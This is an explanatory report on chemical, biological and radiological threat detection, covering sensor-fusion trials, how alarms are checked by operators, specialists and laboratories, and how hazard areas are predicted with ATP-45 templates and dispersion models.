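The EU-SENSE classifier could report one of two test chemicals, "None", or "Other". *Improved detection of chemical threats by sensor data fusion*, the project's account of its methods, reports that with clean sensors in a controlled test, the software identified one of the chemicals with a probability at or close to 100%. When the team blew both chemicals through a wind tunnel at the same time in December 2020, the software reported "Other". This was correct, because the mixture was neither chemical alone, but it would be of little use to a firefighter. The paper suggests having the software check for each substance separately, so that it could report two at once.

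A library of two chemicals is far too small for real use, and the project had neither the time nor the data to build a practical one. It also used substances much less dangerous than chemical weapons, as most outdoor trials do, because releasing a real agent would endanger people. These substances, called simulants, share only some of the agent's properties. A classifier that recognises a simulant shows that the method works, but its hit rate may be different for the real agent.

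Enclosed chambers can narrow that gap. *System undergoes technical demonstration, heads to South Korea* (Vogel, 2015) describes a walk-in chamber at Dugway where scientists planned to expose JUPITR's candidate detectors to live organisms. In earlier laboratories, staff had to remove a biological detector's sensing parts and test them in a small box. The new chamber could hold several complete detectors, and staff could vary the heat, humidity and wind, but it could not reproduce the air of a Korean port.

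A classifier's input varies with the surroundings even when the hazard stays the same. The EU-SENSE software dealt with this by continually updating its baseline for normal air and flagging an anomaly when new readings departed from it. It then tried to identify the cause before proposing an alarm. Some departures were real but harmless, such as those caused by traffic fumes in a half-enclosed tunnel. According to the project's paper, a sensor that responds to a harmless fertiliser is working as designed, though the emergency crew will call the result a false alarm.

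Detectors of the same model can also respond differently from one another. In EU-SENSE, three such detectors differed so much that the team had to treat them as three kinds of sensor. The AVCAD trials had a similar problem. Software trained on one detector may therefore be less accurate on another of the same model, unless someone calibrates each of them.

### What EU-SENSE measured

The finished EU-SENSE network had three nodes, each a box connected to up to five types of chemical sensor. Together they produced about 2,000 values roughly once a second. During the wind tunnel test, one node stood outside the tunnel as a control. Two incidents there show what a mixed set of sensors can do.

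In one case, a spectrometer on the outside node registered an anomaly just as the gas began to flow inside. The team found a small peak in the spectrum where the gas should appear and concluded that a trace had probably escaped. In the other case, one channel of an experimental sensor jumped for no known reason. The node's other sensors and the rest of the network stayed steady, so the team attributed the jump to a fault. They could not have ruled out a real release so easily from the experimental sensor alone.

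Combining several sensors also gave a steadier estimate of concentration than a single spectrometer, which seemed to read too high. These results come from a few tests with a few substances. When the project ended in October 2021, its engineers judged that the system met 130 of 147 requirements. Of the other 17, 15 were optional and 2 remained unmet. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists fewer false alarms among the project's aims. The final report and the methods paper do not give false alarm rates with and without fusion, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

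Szklarski and Oleś identify the shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle to a commercial product. Many measurement campaigns were cancelled because of the pandemic, and some early recordings were unusable. In the finished system, the last step was for a person to accept or decline each proposed alarm.

### Radiation detectors across a city

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had far more data for its SIGMA programme, which began in 2014 and linked radiation detectors across whole cities. Cities have many harmless sources of radiation, including granite buildings and patients who have recently had certain medical treatments.

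SIGMA mapped background radiation in Washington using up to 73 large detectors carried by ambulances and other emergency vehicles from July 2016 to February 2017. DARPA's *Radioactive Threat Detection System Completes Emergency Vehicle Test Deployment in Nation’s Capital* (2017) reports well over 100,000 hours of operation, more than 150,000 miles of driving and thousands of identified sources. A vehicle passing a granite building can compare its reading with earlier ones from the same street, so only an unexpected rise needs attention. In terms of Bayes' rule, the software uses the map to estimate how common harmless readings are at each place.

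DARPA's *Ushering in a New Generation of Low-Cost, Networked, Nuclear-Radiation Detectors* (2016) describes a month-long test of more than 100 networked sensors at a transport hub near New York. According to DARPA, the network was over 100 times better at locating and identifying sources than the equipment already installed there, but the agency does not explain how it calculated this. Every source turned out to be harmless, so the test measured how well the network found radiation but gave little indication of how well it would pick out a threat. The programme also reached its target price of $400 per detector for an order of 10,000 pocket-sized units, about a tenth of the cost of conventional detectors.

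The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey has since put SIGMA into service. In a drill in December 2019, a car carrying caesium-137 approached one of its hubs, and a screen in the police operations centre showed the car's position and the name of the substance. Officers with networked detectors tracked the car to a car park within minutes. DARPA (2020) also reports the officers' view that the new system greatly reduced false positives and let them identify a source without waiting for extra equipment, but it gives no false-positive rates from before or after the change.

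### Adding chemical and biological sensors

SIGMA+ extended the network to chemical, biological and explosive threats. Its first chemical version used weatherproof packages that each held a chemical sensor and a wind sensor. The packages sent their readings to central software, which looked for a release that could have produced the pattern of readings across the network. DARPA's contractors installed the packages at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway in the spring of 2018, and DARPA (2019) reports that the software suppressed false detections by individual sensors there.

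That August, the team released a harmless simulant in the empty speedway by day and by night, in a full range of winds. The network detected every release and gave no false alarms, but DARPA does not state how many releases there were or how long the sensors ran. A short run without false alarms is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. For example, a single detector with a false alarm rate of 1% per hour has a 49% chance of running for 72 hours without one.

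Sensor readings are harder to interpret on a city street than on an empty racetrack. In August 2020, researchers drove laboratory-grade instruments through five Indianapolis neighbourhoods and collected more than 250 hours of background data to train the software. DARPA's *Indianapolis Testing Advances Capabilities of Chemical, Biological Threat Detection Sensors* (2020) gives the example of acetone, a common solvent that can also be used in explosives. Acetone near a nail salon probably has an innocent source, but an unusual concentration in a place with no obvious reason for it may justify a visit. The sensor could give the same reading in both places, but the prior odds of a threat are different.

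Nausner and Hubner apply the same reasoning in their simulation, using an online map to set how common each threat is assumed to be in places such as grassland and road junctions. Moderate errors in these assumptions had little effect on accuracy, but large errors in the map information and the sensor ratings together reduced it sharply.

The best published figure for SIGMA+ is a 75% reduction in nuisance alarms, which are alarms set off by harmless sources. DARPA's *WMD Threat Sensors Integrated, Tested in Police Vehicles* (2021) reports this result from a three-month trial in Indianapolis police vehicles that year. The same reduction in detector A's false alarms, with its hit rate unchanged, would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 0.9% to about 3.7%. That would be a worthwhile gain, though most alarms would still be false. DARPA does not report whether the network's hit rate stayed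 the same, and suppressing nuisance alarms can also suppress real ones.

A citywide fleet was still a goal in 2021. In July 2023, a small fleet of Port Authority vehicles carried the full set of sensors during three weeks of exercises in New York and New Jersey. DARPA (2023) describes plans to hand the system over for long-term use but gives no hit rates or false alarm rates from the exercises.

### What a shared picture did in Korea

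JUPITR's trial at Osan Air Base in June 2015 tested communication more than detection. The team could not release even a harmless simulant there because of local sensitivities, so it played back recordings of releases at Dugway, where the sensors had been set up in the layout planned for Osan. The wind blew mostly from the south at Dugway and from the west at Osan, so the team rotated the whole layout on the map. It also had a truck drive past the base at the matching point in the playback.

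During the exercise, military police noticed the truck and alerted the chemical and biological specialists, who watched it on their own screens and reported back that a standoff detector had alarmed. The U.S. Army's *Project JUPITR early warning system can save lives* (2015) estimates that the system gains up to three or four minutes, depending on distance, wind and the position of the sensors, which is enough time for people to put on masks. This estimate is for one scripted attack, and the participants knew they were in an exercise. The project also aimed to reduce false positives, but the trial could not measure them with recorded alarms.

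Connecting the equipment took much of the effort. The eight sensors used different data formats, and engineers spent months writing and testing software to translate the data. AFCEA's article reported plans to install the system first at a pier in Busan in 2016.

### Lidar, drones and scattered sensors

Lidar can detect a cloud but cannot identify it, so Army engineers have used it to direct other sensors to the cloud. In a 2016 test at Dugway, lidar guided a drone and a ground vehicle towards simulant clouds at night. In the U.S. Army's *Army tests chemical, biological sensor integration in Utah desert*, Samuels, who led the work, says the drone's chemical sensors intercepted the cloud and identified the simulants.

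By 2018 the system could launch a drone without waiting for an operator. At Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, the lidar detected smoke from a machine more than 300 yards away, and the system sent up a drone. According to DVIDS, the drone found the densest part of the cloud and kept tracking it. Soldiers from a chemical company who tried the system expected it to save time and keep people out of danger. The test showed that the cueing worked on a visible plume of smoke, but not how often the lidar would launch the drone for dust or exhaust on an ordinary day.

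The 2018 trial of the radar-cued camera was similarly narrow. The shells burst at heights of 64 and 499 metres, and Samuels gives no hit rate or false alarm rate.

*Deployable Microsensors* (Feeney, 2025) describes a prototype of the scattered microsensors that Samuels has in mind. Each is about the size of a playing card and holds a sensing element, a communications chip and a power source. A drone or a four-legged robot drops the sensors in a pattern, and they relay data to one another until it reaches the soldiers. The Army tested versions in field events from 2023 to March 2025, including one in the Texas desert that measured range and data flow.

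Those events tested the network more than the sensors. The prototype used a commercial element for common organic vapours as a placeholder until chemists could supply one for chemical agents. The team still had to choose the final sensing elements and measure how reliably they detected agents. Patricia McDaniel, a senior Army scientist on the project, said in *DEVCOM CBC innovates and integrates through autonomous technologies* (Rodeheaver, 2024) that no single sensor or type of sensor would be enough. If all the cards were identical, for example, the same harmless vapour could set off every one of them.

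### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have focused on whether separate systems work together. In September 2025, the Pentagon's CPE CBRND tested seven reconnaissance systems side by side at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The two-and-a-half-week exercise involved 27 soldiers with different jobs and levels of experience. Nino (2026), in *Orchestrated for Impact*, reports that the systems exchanged information successfully and that the soldiers' comments will shape later versions. Some of the equipment was still at an early stage, so engineers could still change it. The article contains no figures for accuracy or false alarms.

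Work on the software is at a similar stage. *Army Lab Provides Warfighters with Enhanced Aerosol Detection Capabilities and AI/ML Models* (Bunja, 2025) describes Army researchers collecting airborne samples to train models that would let detectors adapt in the field, though this is still a goal. *Warfighters Assess Emerging Biodefense Tech at DEVCOM CBC* (Games, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, the same Army centre had service members try new air monitors while a truck spread dust to imitate airborne particles.

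The Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), where Nausner and Hubner work, develops fusion software for Austria's defence ministry. AIT's *CBRN sensor systems for crisis management* (2026) states that no widely available system can yet produce a detailed real-time picture of an incident without direct human involvement. It also states that civilian and military information systems can exchange data only to a limited extent, and that systems from different countries can exchange even less.

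## How alarms are confirmed by operators, specialists and laboratories

Alarm adjudication means deciding whether an alarm was caused by a threat, a harmless source or a fault. It is necessary however many sensors contribute to the alarm. It differs from detection, in which an instrument registers something unusual, and from identification, which names the substance. Even a correct identification can leave it unclear whether there is a threat. If a roadside detector correctly identifies radioactive iodine, for example, the source may be stolen medical material or a passenger returning from treatment at a thyroid clinic.

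### Four ways to check an alarm

People usually start with the quickest check and move to slower ones if the cause is still unclear. The times below are rough and vary with the hazard.

| Check | What it adds | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second instrument | Exposes a fault in the first and, if it works on a different principle, some harmless causes | Seconds to about 15 minutes | The same cause can mislead both instruments |
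| The local operator | Knowledge of the surroundings, such as a running engine or a truck's cargo | Minutes | The operator is seldom a specialist |
| A remote specialist | An expert reading of the full data instead of the label on the display | Minutes to hours | The specialist sees only what the operator sends |
| A laboratory | Controlled tests that can separate closely related substances or organisms | Hours to days | Someone has to collect a good sample and deliver it |

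Each check removes false alarms, but it can also dismiss a real one. If a detector catches 95% of hazards, and each of the four checks wrongly dismisses 2% of the real alarms that reach it, the whole procedure catches about 88% of hazards.

An agency can reduce this loss by allowing operators to dismiss an alarm only when they have found its harmless source. Otherwise they pass the alarm on, even if they have found no threat. This creates more work for the specialists and the laboratory.

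### A truck at the border

A radiation portal monitor is a pair of tall panels that vehicles drive between. It counts gamma rays and neutrons, and sounds an alarm if either count rises far enough above the natural background. Governments have installed thousands of portals at border crossings, seaports and airports but report only a handful of seizures of nuclear or radioactive material worldwide each year. Almost every alarm therefore has a harmless cause. GlobalSpec's *Team develops an algorithm for detecting radiation at national borders* lists fertiliser, ceramics and patients who have recently had nuclear medicine treatment as harmless sources.

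For example, suppose 5,000 vehicles a day use a crossing, 1% of harmless vehicles set off the portal, and 1 vehicle in 10 million carries a dangerous source. Officers would deal with about 50 alarms a day. If the portal detects 95% of dangerous sources, they would get a real alarm about once every six years, and more than 100,000 false ones in that time.

When a truck sets off the radiation alarm, an officer sends it to a separate inspection area, asks the driver about the load, reads the cargo documents and has the truck scanned again, more slowly. The second scan helps to locate the source. A load of ceramic tiles raises the count along the whole trailer, while a driver who has had a medical scan raises it only around the cab. If the officer asks the driver to step down and the signal leaves the truck too, the driver is probably the source.

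Next, the officer holds a portable spectrometer where the signal is strongest, and its software identifies the likely radioactive substance. If the substance is natural potassium and the paperwork lists fertiliser, the two match and the officer can release the truck. The officer has reason to hold the truck and call a specialist if the substance does not fit the declared cargo, or if there is a neutron alarm, which ordinary goods rarely cause.

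The documents count as evidence because they come from a source other than the instrument. They can also be false, so officers compare them with the location and energy of the radiation before accepting the driver's account.

### What ERNIE does with the same data

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California developed the Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation tool, or ERNIE, as decision support for officers at ports of entry. ERNIE applies machine learning to data the portals already record, so a port can try it without buying new detectors. A simple alarm depends only on whether a count crosses a threshold. The recording also includes how the count rose and fell as the truck passed, and a classifier can learn which patterns usually come from harmless cargo.

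Testing such software is difficult because border traffic provides many harmless examples and almost no real smuggling. Developers can fill the gap by adding simulated threat signals to recordings of ordinary trucks, but the measured hit rate then depends on how closely those signals resemble real ones. The result is also less certain when there are few test cases. If the software wrongly clears none of 100 simulated threats, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

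As with the nuisance alarms in the Indianapolis police vehicles, a drop in alarms means little unless testers also measure how many threats the software clears by mistake. If a classifier cleared 90% of the harmless alarms at the crossing and 2% of the real ones, officers would handle 5 alarms a day instead of 50, but the overall hit rate would fall from 95% to 93%.

The port could use some of that saving to make the portal more sensitive. Lowering the threshold might raise the portal's hit rate to 99% and its false alarm rate to 5%, as in the earlier example with overlapping scores. After the classifier checks the alarms, 97% of threats and 0.5% of harmless vehicles would reach an officer. Both figures are better than the original portal's. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier handles the extra alarms as well as the old ones. The extra alarms come from weaker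 signals, which are harder to classify.

### Software and human spectroscopists

Few border posts or police forces employ a spectroscopist, a scientist trained to identify substances from their spectra, so they send difficult spectra to specialists elsewhere. American agencies call this service reachback. The U.S. Department of Energy runs one such service, Triage, which connects emergency crews with scientists at the national laboratories at any hour. Officers send the spectrum, a background measurement and details such as the distance to the source.

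Software and specialists tend to make different errors. Identification software gives an answer in seconds and applies the same rules at any hour. But it can misread a weak signal, or a spectrum from an instrument that has drifted out of calibration, because the peaks no longer line up with those in the reference library. It can also assign an unfamiliar substance to the nearest category.

A spectroscopist can notice that every peak has shifted by the same amount, correct for the shift and ask the officer for a longer measurement. But specialists can infer too much from the supporting details. For example, one who has read that the cargo is ceramic may too readily accept that the radiation comes from a natural source. Two specialists may also disagree about a faint peak. Neither specialists nor software can identify a source from a measurement that contains too little information.

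The other drawback is that trained people are scarce, which limits both how many detectors an agency can run and how many results it can interpret. One proposed remedy is to have neural networks monitor many fixed sensors and send only unexplained readings to a spectroscopist, who could then cover far more sensors than if they had to read every spectrum. The gain depends on how well the networks identify those readings.

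The network that monitors the world for nuclear tests also divides the work between software and human analysts. Its 80 planned stations are meant to collect radioactive material from the air and each send a gamma-ray spectrum to an international data centre every day. Software analyses each spectrum, and an analyst then reviews the result. Governments also receive the raw data, so their own scientists can repeat the analysis with different software. Analysts have time for this review because each station sends only one spectrum a day, whereas staff at a busy border crossing could not do the same for every vehicle.

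To compare software fairly with spectroscopists, testers have to give both the same spectra from known sources. The Department of Energy has an open-source tool that tests only the software. It generates synthetic spectra and runs them through manufacturers' identification software, so testers can repeat a measurement many times without handling radioactive material.

Comparing success rates from everyday work would be misleading because specialists mostly see the hard cases. Suppose software correctly resolves 90 spectra out of 100 and marks the other 10 as unclear, and a spectroscopist identifies 7 of those. The spectroscopist's 70% looks worse than the software's 90%, but all 7 are cases that the software could not resolve. (Whether people and machines do better together in general is a separate question, with its own body of experiments.)

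### BioWatch: the laboratory decides first

Laboratories matter much more in biological detection. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started BioWatch in 2003, after letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in 2001, killing 5. The programme collects air in large cities and tests it for a short list of dangerous organisms. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), about 600 collectors, mostly outdoors, draw air through filters in more than 30 areas.

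The collector sounds no alarm. A worker retrieves the filter after up to 24 hours and takes up to 4 hours to deliver it to the laboratory, where staff spend up to 8 hours testing it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. A result arrives 12 to 36 hours after the collector catches the organism. Nobody responds until the laboratory has verified the sample.

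Even then, the result only shows that certain genetic material was on the filter. Local and federal officials have to decide whether it came from an attack. They need to know whether the organism occurs naturally in the area, whether neighbouring collectors picked it up and whether hospitals are seeing unusual illness. If they suspect an attack, they may have to decide whether to hand out antibiotics to a city's residents.

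WRVO (2015), an American public radio station, reported GAO's count of 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014. All the results that prompted an initial response in those years came from the tests for two organisms. GAO found that most were due to a harmless relative of one of them, which lives in the environment and shares the DNA that the test detects. In those cases, the laboratory had correctly detected the DNA, but repeating the same test would have given the same result because both the dangerous organism and its relative carry that DNA.

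The false positives were rare for the amount of testing. Six hundred collectors sampled once a day produce about 219,000 samples a year, so 149 false positives in 12 years would be roughly one in 18,000 samples, though the true proportion may differ because the number of collectors changed. There was still about one false positive a month across the country, and none was an attack. GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, argued that DHS could not credibly assure health officials that a positive result was more than a false alarm.

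It is also unclear how many attacks BioWatch would miss. DHS deployed the system hurriedly, without enough testing, and by 2015 still lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. That year GAO recommended that DHS stop pursuing upgrades until it had set performance requirements and assessed the existing system against them. DHS agreed, but the recommendation was still open in 2021.

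### Attempts to get an answer sooner

DHS first tried to automate the laboratory testing. The third generation of BioWatch, which it began developing in 2003, was to collect air, test it every four to six hours and send the results to health officials without anyone handling a filter. DHS cancelled it in April 2014 because an analysis had not shown enough benefit to justify the cost.

The next plan added sensors, called triggers, that would react to airborne particles at once so that emergency crews could test a sample on the spot. Triggers detect particles that glow under ultraviolet light, and pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can all set them off. DHS dropped the plan in September 2018 because of high costs and false alarms.

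The independent assessors, from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, also advised against the portable tests. Preparing samples outside a laboratory had proved impractical, and the tests would save little time because officials would still wait for laboratory results before taking drastic action. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described similar advice about the handheld devices in the plan that followed, which was that civilian officials would not order an evacuation without genetic testing at a laboratory.

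### BioDetection 21: an algorithm raises the alarm

In 2019, DHS began a new plan called Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21). It kept the triggers but replaced their built-in alarm rules with an anomaly detection algorithm. Like the EU-SENSE software, the algorithm would flag departures from a site's normal air, using data from biological and weather sensors. If it detected an anomaly, an air collector would switch on and an emergency crew would come to test the sample. A laboratory would then verify the result.

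DHS hoped to shorten the wait to between 4 and 9 hours, mostly by no longer leaving filters in place for a day. It also matched the response to the strength of the evidence. After a positive field test, crews could redirect a building's ventilation or keep people out, but handing out medicine would have to wait for laboratory results.

To develop the algorithm, the programme recorded outdoor air in 12 parts of the country during 2019 and added simulated releases to some of the recordings. Staff at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on the project, preferred to have experts rather than an automated process examine the sensor data, because some of it was recorded while the equipment was under maintenance.

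GAO's main objection was that nobody had used such an algorithm to detect biological attacks in a city before. The project depended on the algorithm to make up for sensors that officials knew to be unreliable, and in 2021 it was too early to tell whether the algorithm could do so. Officials planned to run the same sensors in the same place with both the old alarm rules and the new algorithm, then compare false alarm rates, a step GAO considered necessary. Separate chamber tests would have to show whether the algorithm recognised real threats.

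Laboratory PCR tests detect only the DNA sequences they were designed to find. If an algorithm flagged an organism that nobody had seen before, the laboratory would need other methods to confirm the alarm or safely dismiss it.

The most useful evidence on what the algorithm should control comes from a 2020 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the U.S. government. The study estimated the casualties to expect from different designs. Outdoors, the worst designs collected air only after the algorithm had raised an alarm. They missed too many attacks, and when the algorithm failed to raise an alarm, the laboratory had no sample to test. The best designs collected air continuously and used the alarm to speed up the analysis. All these estimates assumed that developers could make the algorithm work, which they had not yet done outside a limited prototype.

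The analysts also warned that local agencies might not tolerate the likely number of false alarms, because each one would tie up staff and cost money. In workshops, health officials and emergency crews worried that the skill of the people doing the field tests would affect the results. DHS decided to start indoors and keep collecting filters daily until users trusted the algorithm.

### Where the two programmes stand

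BD21 has not replaced BioWatch. According to the status notes published with GAO's *Biodefense*, by May 2022 DHS had not acted on a recommendation to assess whether all of BD21's critical technologies were ready. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department paused the programme until it had assessed what capabilities it needed. Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends* reports that a bipartisan commission judged BioWatch a failure and concluded that the attempts to replace it, including BD21, had failed or were failing.

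BioWatch is still running. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists it in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025. Congress then broke up the DHS office that ran it. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* shows $84 million for a "Biological Support Program" moving to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, for fiscal year 2026. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* offers about $35 million in up to 40 grants. The administration has proposed another reorganisation for 2027, and AFCEA reports that BioWatch would keep its funding under that plan.

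DHS is also looking for new technology. A senior official quoted in FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) described about 16 detection technologies under test in the New York subway. *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) reports that the department opened a competition in September 2026 for algorithms that detect and identify biological threats. Newsroom America carried the department's announcement of eight finalists on 17 November. The competition covers both known and unknown threats, so its judges will face BD21's problem of confirming an alarm for which no laboratory test exists.

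### From the border to the battlefield

Armies could use the same sequence of checks, but they could not safely copy the rules for dismissing alarms, because a far larger share of their alarms may be real. The classifier from the border crossing clears 90% of false alarms and 2% of real ones, and only about one in 4.7 million of the alarms it clears there would be real. A battalion might use an equally accurate classifier with a detector that has a 95% hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1% per hour. If the chance of a hazard in any hour were 1 in 20, one in ten of the alarms the classifier cleared would be real.

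An officer can hold a truck for an hour at little risk while a specialist studies the data, but a chemical cloud keeps moving. Slower checks can therefore inform only the decisions that come after troops put on their masks, such as when to unmask or whether to move. After a biological attack, a result that takes 36 hours would come too late to keep troops from breathing in the organism, but it could still help because doctors may be able to treat those exposed before they fall ill.

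Remote advice may also be harder to get in war. A border post has a reliable connection and usually needs advice on only one truck at a time, whereas a brigade may lose its communications just as several units report alarms, and the specialists may have a queue of requests. Civil experience doesn't show how well an operator under shellfire would assess alarms without specialist help.

The problem with biological triggers applies most directly to the military, because the Pentagon uses the same type of sensor in its own early warning work. Officials at DHS and the Army's Chemical Biological Center told GAO that the triggers still gave too many false alarms. GAO lists soil and diesel exhaust among the harmless causes, and both are hard to avoid where an army is driving vehicles across country.

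## How hazard areas are predicted and units are warned

A headquarters has to send its CBRN 3 warning before the slower checks on an alarm are finished, so it relies on a prediction of where the cloud will go. Chemical officers can make that prediction by fitting a standard shape from ATP-45, the NATO manual, to the map, or by running a dispersion model, which calculates how wind and turbulence carry and dilute the cloud.

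### The ATP-45 templates

The simplest chemical template depends only on the wind at the place of release. If the wind is below 10 km/h, the officer draws a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres around the release, because a light wind may carry the cloud in any direction. In a stronger wind, the officer draws a triangle by ruling a line downwind from the attack, marking the hazard distance on it, drawing the far edge across that mark at a right angle, and adding two sides at a set angle to the wind. Units inside the shape get a warning valid for two hours.

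The fuller version also accounts for the size of the attack and the type of agent. For a large attack with an agent that disperses quickly, the triangle extends 15 to 50 kilometres, depending on how stable the air is. Rising warm air on a sunny afternoon mixes the cloud upwards and thins it, while on a clear night the cold air stays near the ground and the cloud remains dangerous for longer.

An officer can draw these shapes with a pencil, without knowing how much material escaped. The drawback is that the template changes abruptly at a wind speed of 10 km/h. When the wind rises from 9.9 to 10.1 km/h, the template for that large attack goes from reaching 10 kilometres to reaching at least 15 and perhaps 50, though nothing in the atmosphere changes so suddenly. The circle is also too small for the faster winds it covers. In two hours, a cloud moving at 5 km/h travels 10 kilometres, to the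 edge of the circle, but one moving at 9 km/h travels 18.

*Potential Use of Transport and Dispersion Model Output to Supplement ATP-45 Hazard* (Platt and Jones, 2010) found the same weakness when it compared the templates with CT-Analyst, a U.S. Navy model of how gas moves through a city. The comparison simulated a one-ton release and halved the length of the templates because the model covered only one hour. In some winds between 5 and 10 km/h, the modelled hazard area spread outside the circular template. Above 10 km/h, the triangular templates for neutral and stable air contained the whole modelled area by a wide margin, but the one for unstable air was too short.

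The extra area inside the triangle protects against errors in the wind direction. When Platt and Jones shifted the wind to either side, the modelled hazard area crossed the triangle's sides at between 9 and 18 degrees, depending on the location, with a median of 11. They consider errors of that size realistic when a single wind measurement is used for a whole hour. An officer who trims the triangle to fit a single modelled plume will put fewer soldiers into suits but lose that margin. The study compared the triangular template with a model, without measurements of a real cloud, so it shows where the two disagree but not which is more accurate.

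A template also doesn't show when the cloud will reach each unit. In *Evaluation of a Military CBRN-Hazard Prediction Procedure with a Lagrangian Dispersion Model*, Carion, Delcloo and colleagues (2022) ran 146 gas releases from a 2014 field campaign in Canada through both a simplified ATP-45 and a more detailed model. In most cases, the modelled plume had completely left the ATP-45 zone before the two hours ended. Towards the end of that period, units inside the zone may be able to safely lower their protective posture while units beyond it are in danger.

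### What a dispersion model calculates

The Gaussian plume equation is the usual starting point for dispersion modelling. It describes a steady release, such as a leaking tank, in a steady wind over flat, open ground:

C(x, y, z) = [Q ÷ (2π u σy σz)] × exp(−y² ÷ 2σy²) × [exp(−(z − H)² ÷ 2σz²) + exp(−(z + H)² ÷ 2σz²)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Concentration at the chosen point, in mass per volume of air |
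| x | Distance downwind of the source, which enters the equation through σy and σz |
| y | Distance to the side of the plume's centreline |
| z | Height above the ground |
| Q | Mass released per second |
| u | Wind speed |
| H | Height of the release, including any rise of the plume |
| σy, σz | Sideways and vertical spread of the plume, which grow with x and depend on the stability of the air |
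| π | The constant 3.14159… |
| exp | The exponential function, the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets |

The first part of the equation divides the material released each second by the volume of air it spreads through. Doubling the release doubles the concentration everywhere, while doubling the wind speed halves it if the spread stays the same, though the cloud then arrives in half the time. The second part describes how the concentration falls on either side of the centreline, to 61% of its peak at one σy and 14% at two. The last part does the same for height, and has two terms because the model assumes the ground reflects material back up.

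The concentration given by the equation also depends heavily on wind direction. Suppose σy is 300 metres at a point 5 kilometres downwind. If the measured wind direction is wrong by 10 degrees, the true centreline there lies about 880 metres from the predicted one. A platoon predicted to be in the middle of the plume would receive only about 1% of the predicted concentration, and another predicted to be safe might receive nearly all of it.

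The software defines the hazard area by drawing a line around every point where the concentration, or the dose that builds up over time, exceeds a chosen limit. A lower limit gives a larger area, so two officers who choose different limits can produce different maps from the same model of the same release.

### When the model fails

The equation fails in very light wind because the wind speed, u, is in the denominator, so the predicted concentration approaches infinity as the wind speed approaches zero. The plume also has no clear direction in such light wind. The equation can represent only a straight plume, so it misses the bend that forms if the wind shifts during the release. Shells release their contents almost at once, so models of an attack usually simulate a puff that grows as it drifts instead of a continuous plume.

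In cities, buildings split the airflow, streets channel it, and gas can linger in sheltered places after the main cloud has moved on. In 2001, researchers built a mock city of shipping containers in the Utah desert and released tracer gases in it. *Comparisons of Transport and Dispersion Model Predictions of the Mock Urban Setting* used the results to test HPAC, a U.S. Defense Department model, and reached conclusions close to those of an earlier test in Salt Lake City. The paper called for a better understanding of how gas moves through cities.

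Heavy gases cause a different error. Chlorine is denser than air, so it stays near the ground and flows into low places. Czech, Platt and colleagues describe anecdotal evidence, mainly from chlorine railway accidents, that models greatly overestimate the consequences of large industrial releases. In those accidents, the locations of dead and injured people and animals did not match the predicted lethal area. A model may still put the cloud in roughly the right place. *Assessment of an Irritant Gas Plume Model for Epidemiologic Study* (Jani, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) compared an HPAC plume for the 2005 chlorine accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, with bleached vegetation and corrosion nearby and found that the locations agreed. A commander choosing a route mainly needs an accurate location, while a medical officer estimating casualties also needs an accurate concentration.

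More elaborate models deal with some of these problems. FLEXPART, which Carion and colleagues used, tracks many simulated particles through forecast winds. It can bend the plume when the wind changes, but it takes longer to run and needs details of the release that may not be available in the first minutes. CT-Analyst avoids the wait because its developers calculate the airflow around a city's buildings in advance. Crabtree (2026), in *Naval Research Lab’s Plume Modeling Tool Now on Mobile Devices*, reports that the Navy has modelled more than 30 locations this way and that emergency crews can now run the tool on a phone. This approach is less useful in cities that have not been modelled.

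FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, compared several hazard prediction tools and judged that HPAC and two others require users with fairly high competence. It also considered a live connection to a weather service highly desirable for HPAC in a crisis. FFI could only compare the tools with one another, because nobody knew how the gas in its scenarios would have spread.

One way to show the uncertainty is to run the model many times with slightly different winds and releases, then map how often each place falls inside the hazard area. Such a set of runs is called an ensemble. Ahmed, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, notes growing support for using ensembles in the early phase of an emergency. *Ensemble atmospheric dispersion modelling of a near-range selenium-75 emission* (Carion, Janssens and Delcloo, 2025) applied the method to a 2019 accident at a Belgian research reactor.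 An ensemble shows only the uncertainty its designers put into it, so if every run assumes the wrong release point, the results can be similar but all wrong.

### Working back from readings to the source

A dispersion model needs to know where, when and how much material escaped, and often all that headquarters has is a few alarms. Source estimation runs the reasoning backwards, from the readings and the weather to the release. *Enhanced Gas Source Localization Using Distributed IoT Sensors and Bayesian Inference* (2024) gives a version for gas sensors, which works as follows:

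1. The software guesses a large number of possible releases. If it knows nothing yet, it spreads the guesses evenly over the map.
2. For each guess, the dispersion model predicts what every sensor should read.
3. The software compares the predictions with the real readings and gives each guess a weight, which is larger the better the match. It then scales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the software copies the good ones, drops most of the poor ones and shifts the copies slightly, so that it can search the area around them.
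5. When new readings arrive, the software repeats the process from step 2.

To decide whether step 4 is needed, the software divides 1 by the sum of the squared weights. The result is the effective number of guesses, which is 1,000 when 1,000 guesses have equal weight and 1 when a single guess has all the weight.

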